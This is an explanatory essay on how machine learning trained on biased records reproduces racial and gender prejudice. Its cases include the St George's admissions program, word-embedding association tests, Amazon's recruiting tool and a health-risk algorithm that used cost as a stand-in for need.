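# How machine learning trained on biased data reproduces and extends racial and gendered prejudice

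## How a model learns from records of past decisions

In machine learning, a computer works out rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. When the examples record how people judged other people, the rules can reproduce prejudices about race and sex in those judgments. Employers, lenders, police forces and hospitals then apply the rules to new cases. Researchers call the result algorithmic bias. One of the earliest documented cases involved a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1980s.

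### The admissions program at St George's

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, St George's rejected about three-quarters of its 2,500 yearly applicants on the written form alone. About 70 per cent of those it interviewed received an offer, so most of the selection happened at the initial screening. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors who did this screening, wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote a program to mimic them. In 1979 the program and the human assessors graded the same applicants and agreed 90 to 95 per cent of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial screening.

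The application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988, *A Blot on the Profession*, *British Medical Journal*). It then applied penalties unrelated to academic merit. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average for their sex.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by accident. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (2020), he recalls walking past an open office door in November 1986 and seeing an administrator, William Evans, working on the applications. Collier asked Evans to enter the applicant on the screen as a Caucasian man, and the score was 19. When Evans entered the same applicant as a non-Caucasian woman, the score was 37. Higher scores were worse, so the applicant would have been interviewed as a Caucasian man but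 rejected as a non-Caucasian woman. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the penalties for being non-Caucasian and for being a woman. Evans had raised the problem in 1984, but his manager had told him to keep it confidential.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, which could act against discrimination under the Race Relations Act. The commission's report, *Medical school admissions* (1988), found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The school may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of its roughly 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. The commission chose not to serve a formal notice on the school. A minister told Parliament that the school had accepted the allegations as proven and revised its procedures (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). The school also offered places to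 three people it had rejected.

The commission wrote that the program "replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors" (quoted in Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*). Later evidence supports that reading. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990, after St George's had scrapped its program. Applicants from ethnic minorities were still 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, even with qualifications and some other predictors taken into account. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin, which suggests that selectors were reacting to applicants' surnames.

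The school did not notice the bias partly because its student body looked diverse. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, against 5 per cent at the Westminster medical school. But Younge (1995) reports in *Figure it out* that 37 per cent of the non-Caucasian students had come in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill leftover places once exam results are out, compared with 11 per cent of Caucasian students. Many of the minority students had therefore got in on their exam grades through this later route. The commission recommended that the national application form ask about race, so that schools could compare the students they admitted with those who had applied. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minority applicants required identifying them.

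### Training data, labels, scores and cut-offs

Franglen set his penalties by hand, but in machine learning the computer works out such values from examples. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius illustrate this with a spam filter. Its builder starts with a million emails, 60 per cent of which people have marked as spam, as training data. Each email has a label, "spam" or "not spam", which is the recorded outcome that the builder wants the system to predict. An email's features are the facts about it that the system may use, such as its length, sender, words and spelling mistakes.

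The model is a formula that turns features into a prediction. In a simple model, each feature has a weight, a number that sets how far the feature pushes the prediction up or down, like Franglen's 15 points. Training usually begins with arbitrary weights. For each example, the computer makes a prediction, compares it with the label, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. Parametric Press' *The Myth of the Impartial Machine* (2019) explains that the builder keeps some of the examples back and tests the finished model on them, to check that it has learned a general pattern rather than memorised the cases it saw.

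The model usually produces a score between 0 and 1, which one can read as the estimated probability that the label applies. To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to choose a cut-off, the score above which the email goes into the spam folder or the applicant gets an interview. *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness*, a teaching text, notes that people often set it at 0.5.

### A hiring model that is accurate about the record

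Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have applied for a job at a company, and 500 of each were qualified. The managers hired 300 of the qualified men, 150 of the qualified women, and nobody else. The company trains a model on this record. The features are each applicant's sex and whether they were qualified, and the label is whether they were hired.

| Applicants | Number | Hired | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
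| Qualified men | 500 | 300 | 0.6 |
| Qualified women | 500 | 150 | 0.3 |
| Unqualified men | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Unqualified women | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Training produces these scores by minimizing the error between the model's scores and the managers' decisions. The label is 1 for a person the managers hired and 0 for a person they did not. A common measure of error squares the gap between score and label for each person and adds up the squares. If the model gives every qualified man the score *s*, the total is 300(1 − *s*)² + 200*s*², which reaches its minimum of 120 when *s* is 0.6. For the qualified women, the total is 150(1 − *s*)² + 350*s*², which reaches its minimum of 105 when *s* is 0.3. Giving the women 0.6 as well, since they are as qualified as the men, would raise their total from 105 to 150. Because training only minimizes this error, it would move the women's score back to 0.3.

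The usual test, on examples held back from training, won't catch the problem either. Those examples come from the same managers, so they contain the same gap, and the model will predict them well. This happened at St George's in 1979. The program agreed with the selectors 90 to 95 per cent of the time, and administrators took this as proof that it could replace them. It did prove that, but no one recognised that it was also fairly good evidence that the program discriminated as much as the selectors did.

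The company does gain some consistency. *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) points out that an applicant's chances can depend on which recruiter reads the résumé, whereas a model can learn from the collective judgement of many recruiters. Suppose half the qualified women in the record were assessed by managers who hired such women at a rate of 0.5, and the other half by managers who hired them at a rate of 0.1. The model has no data on which manager assessed which applicant, so it scores all the women at 0.3. Their chances no longer depend on which manager they get, but the managers' collective bias remains. Franglen got roughly the same result when he sought uniform treatment, because the program penalised every non-European name by the same rule.

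The 0.3 is the rate at which past managers hired qualified women, not an estimate of how well a qualified woman would do the job, although a recruiter who sees a low number next to a name could easily mistake it for one. If the company keeps the common cut-off of 0.5, every qualified man passes and every qualified woman fails, which is a wider gap than the managers left.

### How a language model's training differs

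A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, learns from text that nobody has to label, because the next piece of text serves as the label. The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a passage, and training raises the probability of what the writer actually wrote. If writers follow "the nurse said that" with "she" more often than with "he", the model will give "she" the higher probability, for the same reason that the hiring model favours men. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the datasets as very large and adds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, which follows this first stage. Post-training includes alignment training, in which developers teach the model to behave as they want, often by having people rate its answers, so the model learns from the raters' judgements as well as the writers'. Building a leading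 system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so an employer who asks a chatbot to rank résumés is almost always using a model that somebody else trained, on text the employer did not choose. That model has no single label or 15-point penalty that the employer could look up.

### Two meanings of "bias", two kinds of harm

Statisticians call an estimate biased when it misses the true value in a consistent direction. An online-only income survey will tend to overestimate incomes because it leaves out people without easy internet access, and collecting more answers the same way will not help. In ordinary speech, and in most writing about discrimination, bias means unfairness toward people because of who they are.

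The hiring model is plainly biased in the social sense, but it has no statistical bias as an estimate of who the managers hired. It predicts 0.6 for qualified men and 0.3 for qualified women, which match the rates at which the managers hired them. If a recruiter instead reads the score as the chance that an applicant is qualified, the model is statistically biased too. The true value for all 1,000 qualified people is 1, so the score is too low by 0.4 for the men and by 0.7 for the women. Much of the argument about whether a system "is biased" is about which of these quantities it should predict.

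The two meanings also correspond to different faults in the data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), following the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, distinguishes training data that record discriminatory decisions, as at St George's, from a skewed sample. A builder can often repair a skewed sample by collecting the missing data, but the hiring record already covers every applicant and every decision. Parametric Press regards such representative but biased data as in some sense the harder problem, because what needs fixing is in society.

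Biased systems also cause more than one kind of harm. Allocative harm occurs when a decision withholds something of value, such as the interviews that applicants to St George's lost or the jobs that the women in the example lose. Representational harm comes from demeaning or distorted portrayal and can occur without any decision. ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million labelled pictures that developers have used to train image-recognition systems, drew over 45 per cent of its data from the United States and 3 per cent from China and India together. Systems trained on it would often label a traditional American bride "bride" and an Indian bride "costume". A 2013 study of Google's search advertising found that searches for African-American-sounding names brought up more advertisements hinting at an arrest record than searches for white-sounding names did. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius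 presume that the system had learned from which advertisements people clicked. Such an advertisement does not itself deny anyone anything, but it may well influence a decision if the person searching is an employer with a shortlist.

### Five views and what divides them

People who agree on the facts about St George's still disagree about where the fault lay and what a fair program would have been. Some think the prejudice comes from the data, so a model trained on a fairer record would be fairer. Others hold that developers create much of it through their choice of label, features, cut-off and test. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) identifies seven points, from data collection to deployment, at which harm can enter. Defenders of colour-blindness think a fair system ignores race, and many say the same of sex. Their critics answer that in a society that already ranks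 people by race and sex, any neutral-looking rule will reproduce that ranking, and the claim of neutrality will hide it. Still others compare the model with the selectors it replaces and argue that an algorithm can be fairer, since an investigator can find a 15-point penalty in a program and delete it.

These views differ on five questions, most of them partly empirical. Would the hiring model have been fair if the company had withheld the applicants' sex, given that the model might still use a proxy, meaning other information that helps predict sex? Do models only copy the disparity in their data, or do they enlarge it? Do biased decisions produce data that seem to confirm them? When two groups really differ in the data, is an unequal prediction prejudiced or just correct? Does training a model to be fair remove the prejudice or only make it harder to see?

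## The view that the prejudice comes from the data

People who hold this view point out that a learning method has no opinions about anybody. It searches the training data for regularities and keeps the ones that help it predict. If the people who produced the data were prejudiced, their prejudice is one of those regularities, and the method learns it just as it learns grammar. In IEEE Spectrum's *AI Learns Gender and Racial Biases From Language*, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says that trained models "don't magically acquire objectivity by virtue of existing". The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) likewise says that AI systems "learn from an unequal past".

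*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) makes the best-known case for the view, using ordinary text. It uses "bias" for any regularity that a model finds in language, harmless or not, and "prejudice" only for the unacceptable ones. The learning method does not separate the two. A program that can learn from text alone that people like flowers better than insects will also learn whose names people like better, because both preferences appear in the text as the same kind of pattern. Narayanan concluded in Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* that AI trained on language "will inevitably imbibe these biases as well".

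### How prejudice gets from text into numbers

A program first counts which other words appear near each word in a large body of text, say within ten words. Words that people use in similar ways end up with similar counts. The underlying idea, which Bryson (2017) explains in a blog post, is that a word's meaning may be nothing more than the way people use it.

The program then compresses each word's counts into a list of about 300 numbers, called a word embedding. After compression, two words can have similar lists even if they rarely occur together. For example, "John" and "salary" can have similar lists without ever appearing together, as long as both often appear near words like "office" and "director".

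To compare two words, researchers treat each word's list of numbers as an arrow and calculate the cosine of the angle between the arrows, called the cosine similarity. They multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. The cosine similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A small example shows the arithmetic, using two invented raw counts per word instead of 300 compressed numbers. Suppose "salary" occurs 50 times near "company" and never near "children", while "wedding" occurs 50 times near "children" and never near "company".

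| Name | Times near "children" | Times near "company" | Cosine with "salary" | Cosine with "wedding" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 30 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Paul | 35 | 35 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Lisa | 35 | 35 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Amy | 40 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

For John and "salary", the sum of products is 30 × 0 + 40 × 50 = 2,000. Both arrows have length 50, so the cosine is 2,000 / 2,500 = 0.80.

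The Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan and her co-authors devised, turns such differences into a single number. It takes two sets of target words, *X* and *Y* (here the male and the female names), and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B* (career words and family words). The association of one word *w* is

*s*(*w*) = mean cosine of *w* with the words in *A* − mean cosine of *w* with the words in *B*

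and the effect size is

*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all the words in *X* and *Y*

In the example, the male names average +0.10 and the female names −0.10, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.14, so *d* is 0.20 / 0.14, or about 1.4. The maximum is 2, reached only when all the male names share one value and all the female names share a different one. To check whether the result could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the target words into two random sets of equal size and count how often the shuffled gap exceeds the real one.

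### What Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found

Caliskan and her co-authors modelled their test on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists introduced in 1998 to measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Most people are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed, and psychologists take the time difference as a measure of the association. Caliskan and her co-authors replaced reaction time with cosine similarity and reused the psychologists' word lists. They used a public embedding that other researchers had already trained on 840 billion words of web text, so they had no chance to tune it towards the result. The version that *Science* published in 2017 reports these effect sizes, among others.

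| Association | In people | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant words | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant words | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male words with science, female words with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

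Every association that Caliskan and colleagues tested came out in the same direction as in people. They warn that the "subjects" of their test are words, so an effect size of 1.81 for career and family, against 0.72 for the 39,000 people who took the human version, does not mean that the web is more sexist than those people. The researchers could test only associations for which psychologists had published suitable word lists.

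They also ran the test on names from a hiring experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to be offered an interview than those with African American names. In the embedding, the European American names were also closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 on two word lists. A résumé-screening program built on such an embedding would start out with the same bias as the employers, though the result doesn't prove that language shaped the employers' choices.

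The same embedding also contained accurate information. The researchers measured how strongly each of 50 occupation words leaned towards female words, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labour statistics for 2015. For names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jesse, the correlation with the percentage of people with each name who were women was 0.84.

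These associations affected products already in use. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate turned two Turkish sentences with the same structure into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". Across the 50 occupations, the occupation word's gender association predicted almost perfectly which pronoun Google Translate used.

### A century of American text

If prejudice comes from the data, the same method should produce different prejudices from different texts. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) could check this in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* because other researchers had trained a separate embedding on American books and other writing from each decade between the 1910s and the 1990s. The training method was always the same, so differences between the decades should come from the text.

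In the 1910 embedding, the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames, compared with white surnames, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive", which reflect a later stereotype. Words for intelligence became more associated with women after the 1960s, while words for physical appearance showed no clear trend. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but had dropped out of the top hundred by 1990. The average gender association of occupations also moved towards neutral from the 1950s on, as more women entered them.

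This is good evidence that the prejudice comes from the data, but published writing may not match what most people of the time thought. The study also leaves out Black Americans, because it identifies ethnic groups by surname, and Black and white Americans largely share the same surnames.

Embedding bias closely matches labour statistics, but Garg and colleagues also found that it seems to reflect popular belief where the two differ. They drew on ratings by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, of how stereotypically male or female various occupations seemed. When they used both these ratings and the real share of women to predict the bias in a modern embedding, the ratings still predicted it, but the real share no longer added anything significant.

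### Amazon's recruiting tool

An employer's own files can have the same effect. The standard example is a recruiting tool at Amazon. Public knowledge of how it worked comes from press reports, chiefly the Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

Amazon reportedly had a team working from 2014 on software that would score applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They gave higher scores to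 résumés with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' résumés. They gave little weight to programming skills, which most applicants listed.

One would expect this from models that had learned from past hiring. A skill that nearly everyone lists doesn't help distinguish the people a company hired from those it rejected, so it gets a weight near zero. The word "women's" gets a negative weight if the company seldom hired people whose résumés contained it. But Dastin does not report which label the models were trained to predict. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Rachel Goodman of the American Civil Liberties Union assumes that the tool looked for résumés like those of existing staff and was therefore "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the existing workforce. If the tool learned only what was typical of applicants,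 it could have scored women lower because they were unusual among them, even if Amazon's recruiters had treated everyone fairly.

Amazon edited the models to ignore the offending terms, but Dastin's sources said the models could still sort people in other discriminatory ways. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the prejudice and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

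### Online images and generated résumés

Nobody outside Amazon has the company's data, so the Amazon story can't show how much of a model's bias comes from its data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) could measure this for image models in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, which developers have used to train CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The researchers used automatic classifiers to label the apparent sex and race of almost 200 million people in the collection. People who looked Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related captions three times as often as their share of the collection would predict, and people who looked Black about one and a half times as often. People who looked white appeared with such captions 22 per cent less often than expected.

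They then tested more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", most of them taken from *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024). For each word, Girrbach and colleagues calculated how often the matching pictures showed women rather than men. They also measured whether CLIP placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men, using a cosine measure much like the one above, and counted the women in pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, which learned from a similar collection. A straight-line prediction from the training pictures accounted for roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in the models' gender bias.

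That is a lot for such a simple predictor. The remainder may come from indirect associations in the data or from the training process, which may amplify the bias. The figure is a correlation, since the researchers did not retrain CLIP on altered data to see whether its bias would change. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the pictures that matched the words showed people who weren't white.

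A model can match its data closely even when the data misrepresent the world. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, tested for this using age, for which there are official figures. According to the US census, working women and men do not differ systematically in age. Yet in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sites, women were consistently younger than men. The gap does not seem to come from mistakes by the people or programs judging the faces, because on the film site IMDb, where the celebrities' real ages were known, the women pictured were 6.5 years younger on average. In service and production industries, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google's pictures showed the men as older. This comparison works only for whole industries, because the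 census does not break ages down by sex for single occupations.

Text had the same slant. In GPT-2 Large, an older language model from OpenAI, the kinds of people more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87). Eight other language models showed a similar pattern.

In June 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. The prompts differed only in the occupation and the applicant's name, and the male and female names matched in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less experience. ChatGPT then scored the résumés out of 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women, so older men scored highest. Men's extra gain was small, about 0.04 points per year of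 age, or one point over 25 years. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

Guilbeault and colleagues trace these assumptions to the internet text that ChatGPT learned from. That is plausible, because women consistently appear younger than men online. But ChatGPT had also gone through alignment training, and an experiment on the finished product cannot separate the effects of that training from those of the text.

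People also learn the distortion. In another experiment, with 459 Americans, one group searched Google for pictures of occupations while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. In the first group, people who chose a picture of a woman for an occupation then estimated the average age in that occupation to be 5.46 years lower than did those who chose a picture of a man.

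### False records and true records of injustice

The view makes a practical prediction: cleaner data should give a cleaner model. Whether this helps depends on what is wrong with the data.

The age gap online does not reflect the real population, and census data can be used to correct it. A developer could add pictures of older women until the ages matched the census. Deleting offensive material would not be enough, because no single picture of a young woman is offensive and the error appears only in the total. Stanford University (2025) reports that the researchers criticise companies for relying on simplistic filters.

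The link between occupations and gender largely reflects reality. Most engineers in 2015 were men, so an embedding that associates "engineer" with men is accurate in that respect, even if discrimination helped to produce the imbalance. Bryson recalls that when someone told her she had just proved prejudices true, she replied that "some biases reflect some aspects of historic reality" and that others are simply false. For example, people still associate the left hand with badness, even though it has been centuries since many Europeans believed that the left side of the body was bad. Similarly, the unpleasant associations of African American names may accurately reflect how people write while being false about the people who have those names.

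If the record is accurate, it has no errors to correct. In the earlier example, the company's managers hired 300 of 500 qualified men and 150 of 500 qualified women. The company could raise the women's score to the men's 0.6 by relabeling 150 rejected women as "hired". The new model would treat qualified men and women alike, but it would have learned from 150 decisions that the managers never made. The company may well be right to do this, but its reason would be a belief about how the managers should have decided, which it can't get from the record.

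Caliskan and her co-authors advise developers to choose training text with as little prejudice as possible, but they doubt that cleaning the text will achieve much. "Eliminating bias is eliminating information", they write, and whether the information is harmful depends on its use. A program that screens applicants should not associate engineering with men, but a historian needs that association to estimate from old job advertisements how many engineers were men. Ideas of what counts as prejudice also change. Psychologists had found that people stigmatise mental illness more than physical illness. Caliskan and her co-authors found the same pattern in the embedding, and they ask who should decide whether it needs correcting.

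For these reasons, Narayanan and Bryson are sceptical about removing bias from embeddings. They would rather let a model learn what the world has been like and give it separate rules about how to act. Narayanan says in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* that developers should "treat biases as part of the language" and specify explicitly what is acceptable. Bryson gives the example of a smartphone keyboard, which predicts the next word from what people usually write but never suggests some common words because engineers have blocked them.

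## The view that developers' choices create much of the prejudice

People who hold this view agree that models pick up prejudice from records, but they emphasize the choices developers make about those records. Before training can start, developers have to decide what the model will predict, whose records to collect, which categories to sort people into, and which mistakes matter most. Different decisions would produce different data about the same world.

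In the hiring example, the company trained its model to predict whom the managers had hired, and the model scored qualified women half as high as qualified men. If the company had instead used its records of who was qualified as the label, a model trained on the same 2,000 applicants would have scored qualified men and women alike.

### A blurred photograph of Barack Obama

The view became widely known through an argument on Twitter in June 2020. Researchers had released PULSE, a program that turns a pixelated photograph into a sharp face. PULSE searches the faces that another model, StyleGAN, can generate and picks one that matches the pixelated photograph when shrunk. It can't recover the original face. Someone gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned a white man. It also turned Muhammad Ali into a white man and gave Asian women white features, according to VentureBeat's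 *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*.

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, responded that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said StyleGAN had learned from mostly white faces, and the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then led Google's work on ethical AI, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected their tweets and many of the replies.

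LeCun said he had meant that data had become the main cause, not the only one. Engineers used to design features by hand and could build their assumptions into them, whereas modern networks learn their own features from raw pixels. He listed four other causes: the design of the features, the model's architecture, its training objective, and how people deploy it. He added that choosing one type of network over another would not by itself make a system favour any group.

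The artist Mario Klingemann tested this by using StyleGAN on the same pixelated photograph. He started the search from different random points and got more faces that weren't white. StyleGAN could evidently produce such faces, so PULSE's search method was probably part of the problem. But he tested only one photograph, and the mostly white training pictures may still explain why white faces were so much easier to find.

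Gebru objected to more than search procedures. In a talk quoted by Last Week in AI, she said, "Fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math". She thought it was also about society, and that engineers could not leave the social part to others.

### The points at which developers choose

In their framework of seven sources of harm, the computer scientists Harini Suresh and John Guttag arranged these choices in the order developers make them. They complained that the term "biased data" covers too many faults to help anyone fix one. The first version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), listed six sources. The later version added learning bias, which *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) describes as modelling choices that widen gaps in performance.

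| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data describe a state of affairs that the developer may not want to reproduce | In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies; should a picture search for "CEO" show 5% women? |
| Representation bias | The data include too few people of some kind | A smartphone app collects little data from older and poorer people |
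| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor substitute for what the developer wants to know | Painkillers prescribed, used as a measure of pain |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different ones | The same disease develops differently in women and men |
| Learning bias | The training method widens a gap in performance | Training minimises the average error, which a large group dominates |
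| Evaluation bias | The test cases do not resemble the people who will use the system | Developers test a face program mostly on light-skinned faces |
| Deployment bias | People use the system in a way its developers did not plan for | A judge reads more into a risk score than it was built to convey |

Only historical bias exists before the developer does anything, and even then the developer decides whether to reproduce it.

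Suresh and Guttag use two imaginary colleagues to illustrate why the distinctions matter. One has a smile detector that too often misses women's smiles, and she fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model that learned from people's ratings of job candidates and scores women lower. Collecting more data on women changes nothing, because the new ratings come from the same kind of rater.

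### Predicting cost in place of need

The best evidence for the view comes from American health care. Many hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one widely used tool with access to its inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' later medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified the top 3 per cent for the programme and asked doctors to consider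 everyone above the 55th percentile.

If the score measured need, Black and white patients with the same score should have been equally ill. Written as a formula, the test is

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white]

where *R* is the score, *Y* is the outcome, and E means the average. With illness as the outcome, the tool failed. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients with the same scores as white patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

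The manufacturer had trained the tool to predict total medical spending, and it did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending made them look healthier than they were. They had less surgery and specialist care, though they used emergency rooms and dialysis more. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues looked to other explanations, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own prejudice.

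To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a correction in which they replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used data on how ill patients turned out to be, which nobody can know in advance, so it overstates what the manufacturer could have achieved.

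A second experiment better reflects the options the manufacturer had. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's records, changing only the label from one to the next.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
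| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. Those selected also accounted for less of the total spending, which a hospital would count as a loss if it ran the programme only to find expensive patients. Obermeyer and colleagues answer that these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, not by lowering costs across the board.

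The doctors who made the final decisions did little to correct the tool. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost, used with the same features and training process, cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

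Developers did not have to be prejudiced to choose cost as a measure of health needs. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that spending figures summarise those needs efficiently, appear in many datasets and need no cleaning. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, also uses past spending to set risk scores and payments. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose warn in *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* that those figures contain long-standing disparities. Other fields have equally convenient substitutes, such as using arrests to measure crime, an example from *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024).

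Obermeyer remains optimistic about medical AI. His *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform* (2025) describes a newer model that predicts sudden cardiac death from the heart's electrical trace. That outcome depends much less than a medical bill does on how much care a patient received. He told Congress that proper evaluation can catch and prevent racial bias, but that developers train most current tools on patients who live near academic medical centres in Boston, Rochester and San Francisco. Many tools authorised by the Food and Drug Administration are based on small datasets from a single site, with little information about bias. Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* (2026) still finds that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are developing ways to detect unfairness. He wants them to audit tools before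 buying them and to require transparency in the contract.

### Whose faces dominate the average

A developer can choose a sensible label and still build a system that works badly for some people. Suppose a share *p* of the training examples comes from group A and the rest from group B. The average error that training minimises is

average error = *p* × (error for A) + (1 − *p*) × (error for B)

If group A makes up 95 per cent of the examples and group B the other 5 per cent, cutting A's error rate by one percentage point lowers the average by 0.95 points. B's error rate would have to fall by 19 points to have the same effect. When the model can't serve both groups well, training will therefore lower A's error rate by one point even if that raises B's by up to 19. This happens even when the sample isn't skewed. Suresh and Guttag point out that a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population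 also makes up 5 per cent of a perfectly representative sample.

The conflict shrinks if the model is flexible enough to learn both groups' patterns and is trained on plenty of examples from each group. A developer can also change the formula so that both groups' errors count equally.

During the PULSE argument, the researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi also suggested changing how error is measured. Even with the whole American population as training data, he wrote, minimising squared error would make almost everyone look white, while minimising absolute error might make more people look Black. The example is doubtful, because if a single number had to represent everybody's skin tone, minimising squared error would give the mean, which the minority shifts slightly, and minimising absolute error would give the median, which falls within the majority. But he was right that the choice of error measure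 can change who gets a bad result.

The best-known evidence of unequal performance is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate was 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Developers could easily have missed the gap, because lighter-skinned people made up about 80 and 86 per cent of two standard sets of test photographs, so a program could do badly on darker-skinned women and still get an excellent overall score.

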